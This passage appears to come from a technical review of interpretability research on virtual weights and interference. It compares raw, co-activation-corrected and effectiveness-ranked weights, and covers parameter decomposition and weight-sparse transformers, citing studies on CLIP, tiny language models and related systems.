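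where $l$ runs over the layers in between.

These weights describe the transcoder, which only approximates the model. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, trained cross-layer transcoders on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The transcoders explained 85 to 95% of the variance in the MLP outputs, averaged over layers, with the largest errors in the middle layers. The errors can compound when transcoders replace several layers at once.

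### Two unrelated features with a large virtual weight

Take a stream with two dimensions and three features in an earlier layer: one for French text, one for dates and one for baseball. A later feature $T$ raises the scores of French words, so it should respond to French. French text contains many dates, so $T$ must also ignore dates. Let $T$ read along $(1, -0.75)$:

| Earlier feature | Writes along | Virtual weight to $T$ |
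|---|---|---|
| French | $(1,\,0)$ | 1 |
| Dates | $(0.6,\,0.8)$ | 0 |
| Baseball | $(0.8,\,-0.6)$ | 1.25 |

The requirements for French and dates fix both coordinates of $T$'s reading direction. The baseball weight is a by-product, yet it is the largest of the three, so ranking the inputs by virtual weight would suggest that $T$ is mainly about baseball.

An SVD does no better, because it returns $T$'s reading direction scaled to length one, $(0.8, -0.6)$, which is exactly the baseball direction. Composing the two layers doesn't help either. If the three earlier features respond to perpendicular inputs $b_F$, $b_D$ and $b_B$, the product's only input direction is $b_F + 1.25\,b_B$ up to scale, a mixture of French and baseball.

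The effect of the baseball weight depends on the rest of the model. If nothing else feeds $T$, baseball turns it on and the model wrongly favours French words. If another feature, active on all sports text, has a virtual weight of −2 to $T$, $T$ stays off and the baseball weight has no effect. The baseball weight is an interference weight in both cases because it comes from sharing dimensions and serves no learned function.

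### Correcting for how often features are active together

According to *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026), Ameisen and colleagues found many suspicious weights of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's language models. Many virtual weights connected features that were never active together across millions of tokens. Interference was the original reason for tracing individual prompts instead of reading the global weights, which are the same for every input.

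To make the global weights more useful, Ameisen and colleagues reweighted them by statistics on how the two features are active together. They call one version expected residual attribution and also introduced a variant that takes the target feature's activity into account. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, use a simpler correction:

$$\hat V_{ts} = P(\text{both } s \text{ and } t \text{ are active})\; V_{ts}.$$

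Suppose that French and $T$ are active together on 4% of tokens, while the sports feature keeps $T$ off whenever the text is about baseball. The corrected weight is 0.04 for French and 0 for baseball, as intended. But the sports feature's weight of −2 also becomes 0, because the sports feature turns $T$ off and so the two are never active together. Without the sports feature, baseball turns $T$ on, so baseball and $T$ are active together on every baseball token and the correction keeps the harmful link. Co-activation can therefore remove connections that are never used, but it misses inhibition and doesn't show whether a used connection is helpful.

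### Measuring which weights help

Turner and colleagues trained a transformer small enough to measure both. It has one layer, four heads, 256 stream dimensions, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and no layer normalisation. They replaced its MLP layer with a transcoder of 4,096 features and added the transcoder's error back on each input. Multiplying out the paths between tokens, positions, features and output scores turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights.

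They define a weight's effectiveness as how much it changes the model's predictions, using an estimate of the KL divergence between the predictions with and without it. Suppose a weight $w$ connects a source with activation $s$ to the score of token $j$, and the model gives that token probability $p_j$. Then

$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac12\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\big].$$

A weight of 3 to a token with probability 0.001 is about 23 times less effective than a weight of 1 to a token with probability 0.3, if both sources have an activation of 1 equally often. A large weight can have little effect when the rest of the model already makes the token very unlikely. For weights into a feature, Turner and colleagues recompute whether the feature would be active without the weight, so this measure counts inhibition, unlike the co-activation formula.

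A weight's helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when one removes it:

$$\text{helpfulness} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\log\!\big(1-p_j(1-e^{-sw})\big) + s\,w\,\mathbf 1[\,j \text{ is the next token}\,]\Big].$$

If token $j$ never immediately follows the source, only the logarithm remains, which is negative for any positive weight. A positive weight is therefore always harmful in this case.

Their main example is the direct path from the token "IN", as in "ACETYLCHOLINE". Its largest virtual weight promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training set. This weight is harmful by the argument above, and it is about a thousand times less effective than the token's most effective weights. When Turner and colleagues ranked the weights by effectiveness instead of size, "utions" disappeared from the top of the list and "E", the correct ending, rose to second place. This is good evidence that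 interference occurs in a trained transformer, because the direct path involves only tokens and can't be an artefact of a poor transcoder.

Large weights aren't always misleading. A feature for Chinese text has its largest weights to the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and these weights are helpful. But the largest weights of a feature for word endings in French and other European languages misleadingly promote Arabic script. Ranking by effectiveness moves these weights down, though some harmful weights remain among those ranked most effective.

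Another feature is active on newlines in code, yet its largest positive inputs come from position. Position reaches it directly and through attention, and the two contributions nearly cancel. Their sum is never more than about 30% of what the feature needs to become active. The most effective direct inputs are negative weights from other whitespace tokens, which stop the feature from responding to them. Both positional paths are sometimes active, so neither is spurious in that sense, but looking at only one gives the wrong explanation.

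In a sample of 1,111 weights, helpful and harmful ones occurred at all sizes. High effectiveness distinguished them better than size did. In each of the six families of paths, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Weights with moderate effectiveness included both kinds, so only a high score is good evidence of a useful link.

Removing weights in order of effectiveness, starting with the least effective, also worked well. Removing the bottom 70% raised the loss by 0.01 from 3.38, and removing the bottom 85% raised it by 0.07. Removing the smallest weights raised the loss much more. Nearly half of a random sample of 7,765 weights were helpful on average, though many were only slightly so. Turner and colleagues estimate that keeping 90% of the total helpfulness would take 2.4% of the virtual weights, or about 8 million, nearly three times the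 number of parameters in the original model. They conclude that finding better features would do more for interpretability than a better way to filter the weights.

The model in the experiment has only one layer, so it has no virtual weights from one MLP layer's features to another's. These weights matter most for reading circuits in larger models, and the leak calculation gives strong reason to expect interference there too. Estimating helpfulness also takes a lot of data. Turner and colleagues used a billion tokens to estimate it for the sampled weights, about ten times as much text as the model was trained on.

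### Concept circuits in vision transformers

To study links between layers, Chen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on three image models: CLIP; DINO, which learns from images without labels; and a transformer trained to classify ImageNet photographs. For each class, they started from the features most active in the last layer and followed the strongest corrected weights backwards. This gives a graph of concepts meant to hold for all images of the class.

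To check the graphs, they took 50 ImageNet classes, replaced the activations of ten upstream concepts with their averages, and measured accuracy:

| How the ten concepts were chosen | CLIP | DINO | Supervised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None replaced | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| At random | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Largest raw virtual weights | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Most often active together | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
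| Virtual weights corrected for co-activation | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

The corrected weights identify more important concepts than either component alone, by a wide margin in CLIP and the supervised model. In DINO they outperform the raw weights by only 0.05, which is hard to interpret because random replacement changes CLIP's accuracy by 0.06 in the wrong direction.

However, this experiment removes concepts rather than the links between them. A concept can matter for a class because it feeds the output or some other feature, even if the link in the graph does nothing. Testing a link would require subtracting only what the earlier feature contributes to the later one's input, while leaving the earlier feature's other effects in place. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs don't fully capture causal relations and that transcoders reflect attention only indirectly.

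They also use the weights to look for shortcuts that a model has learned. They count a concept as a spurious correlation if it has a large weight to a class but is rarely active together with it. This picked out graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds, both of which earlier work had also found. But interference can also produce large weights between features that are rarely active together, which is why they corrected the weights. Agreement with earlier findings in two classes is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many of the other candidates are real.

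### Learning the pieces of a weight matrix

One can also learn a decomposition of the weights themselves. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, did this for a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, in a project led by the interpretability company Goodfire. They write each weight matrix as

$$W = \sum_c U_cV_c^\top + \Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is a remainder that training keeps small. Each piece has one input and one output direction, like a singular component. But the directions need not be perpendicular, and there can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns.

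A separate network estimates how important each piece is at each position in the text, as a number $g$ between 0 and 1. Training multiplies each piece by some number between $g$ and 1 and requires the model's predictions to stay nearly the same. Some of these numbers are random, and an optimiser chooses others to disrupt the predictions as much as possible. An unimportant piece must therefore be removable in any combination with the others. This matters when two pieces cancel, because removing both would change nothing, and a test that always removed them together would wrongly classify both as unimportant.

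The method splits one matrix at a time but measures each piece's importance by its effect on the whole model's output. A direction that no later layer uses counts as unimportant, however large its gain, whereas the matrix's own SVD can't take later layers into account. About 10,000 of the 38,912 pieces in 24 matrices are in use, and an average position needs 205. The decomposition leaves out a good deal, since scaling every piece by its importance raises the loss from 2.71 to 2.99, a level the original model reached after about 9% of its training.

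Within a layer, Bushnaq and colleagues multiply query pieces by key pieces to get a table of virtual weights for each head and each distance between positions. One query-key pair interacts strongly at short distances in several heads. Removing its query piece greatly reduces attention to recent tokens, while removing most other query pieces has little effect. Scoring pairs of heads would have split this mechanism among the pairs.

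They do not multiply pieces from different layers, and say that they have not studied structures like virtual attention heads. Their evidence for links between layers comes from gradients on individual prompts. In one prompt, the model has to close an angle bracket after "u , v". A layer-2 query piece that helps the model look for the opening bracket receives a large contribution from a layer-1 attention output that is active on markup and code. This looks like Q-composition. Removing the layer-1 attention outputs at that position lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.547 to 0.015, but it also removes everything else those outputs do.

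Another prompt, "The princess lost", shows how easily a small circuit can mislead. Six pieces are enough to produce the answer "her" but are only a small part of how the model arrives at it. The full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586, and the six pieces alone raise it to 0.895. They form two paths, one carrying information about the princess and the other about the verb. When the optimiser is free to switch other pieces partly back on, the probability falls below 0.0005. Under the same kind of attack, a graph of 150 pieces still gives "her" a probability of 0.443.

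### Models with few nonzero weights

If most weights are zero, it may be possible to interpret the rest without any decomposition. Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on Python code with about 99% of its weights fixed at zero, and found compact circuits for specific behaviours. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether each nonzero MLP weight has a simple role across all text.

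They removed one weight, recorded where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short Python condition to describe those places. They then restored the weight only where the condition held. A good condition recovers at least 75% of the lost performance, and its opposite recovers at most 25%. It must also hold at no more than half of all positions. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim checked each condition on ten new samples of text:

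| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 0.4% |

The abstract gives a range of 12 to 31% for the sparse models, which matches none of the rates in the results. The difference from dense models is still large, and it persisted when other language models wrote the conditions. In one neuron that responds to numbers, separate weights matter for one-, two- and three-digit numbers. But the conditions only describe when a weight matters, not what it does, and the study doesn't test links between layers.

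Sparse weights should also make those links easier to interpret. Suppose the stream has 1,000 dimensions and 1% of the entries in both a writer's and a reader's matrix are nonzero, in random places. Each virtual weight is then a sum of 1,000 terms, each nonzero with probability 0.0001, so about 90% of the virtual weights are exactly zero. In a dense model, almost none are. Turner and colleagues also mention work that makes virtual weights sparse directly, by training cross-layer transcoders with most of the virtual weights between features masked out.

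Sparsity makes models less capable, and what researchers learn from a sparse model may not apply to the dense models in use. Drori (2026) trained sparse models on simple stories and found that the small circuits extracted from them can be readable and still misrepresent the computation.

### Connections that ordinary text leaves unused

The main objection to composed matrices is that a large product shows that a connection is possible, not that the model uses it. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is an example for features, as component 8.3.0 was for heads in GPT-2 small. Single matrices have the same weakness, since a large singular value doesn't show that the matching input ever occurs. But the objection is more serious when someone presents a composed matrix as a mechanism, because that is a stronger claim.

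Measuring each connection on text is the most successful approach so far. Turner and colleagues show that it works for the strongest connections in a tiny model, and Chen and colleagues show that it improves the choice of important concepts in larger models. As before, the results depend on the sampled text, so a connection that is unused there may be used on very different text.

Bushnaq and colleagues' results give some reason for this caution. Removing pieces that their method classes as unimportant can drastically change the model's predictions when an optimiser chooses how much of each to remove. The KL divergence from the original model is 0.83 after 20 optimisation steps and 40 after 320. However, the optimiser edits the weights, which no ordinary input can do, so the result doesn't show that unusual text would have the same effect.

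A more direct test would use inputs that activate the source feature of an apparently unused weight but not whatever normally overrides that weight. In the example with $T$, such an input would be text about baseball that does not activate the sports feature. If $T$ became active on that text, the virtual weight would have predicted a failure that no co-activation statistic could reveal. Neither Turner and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues report such a test.
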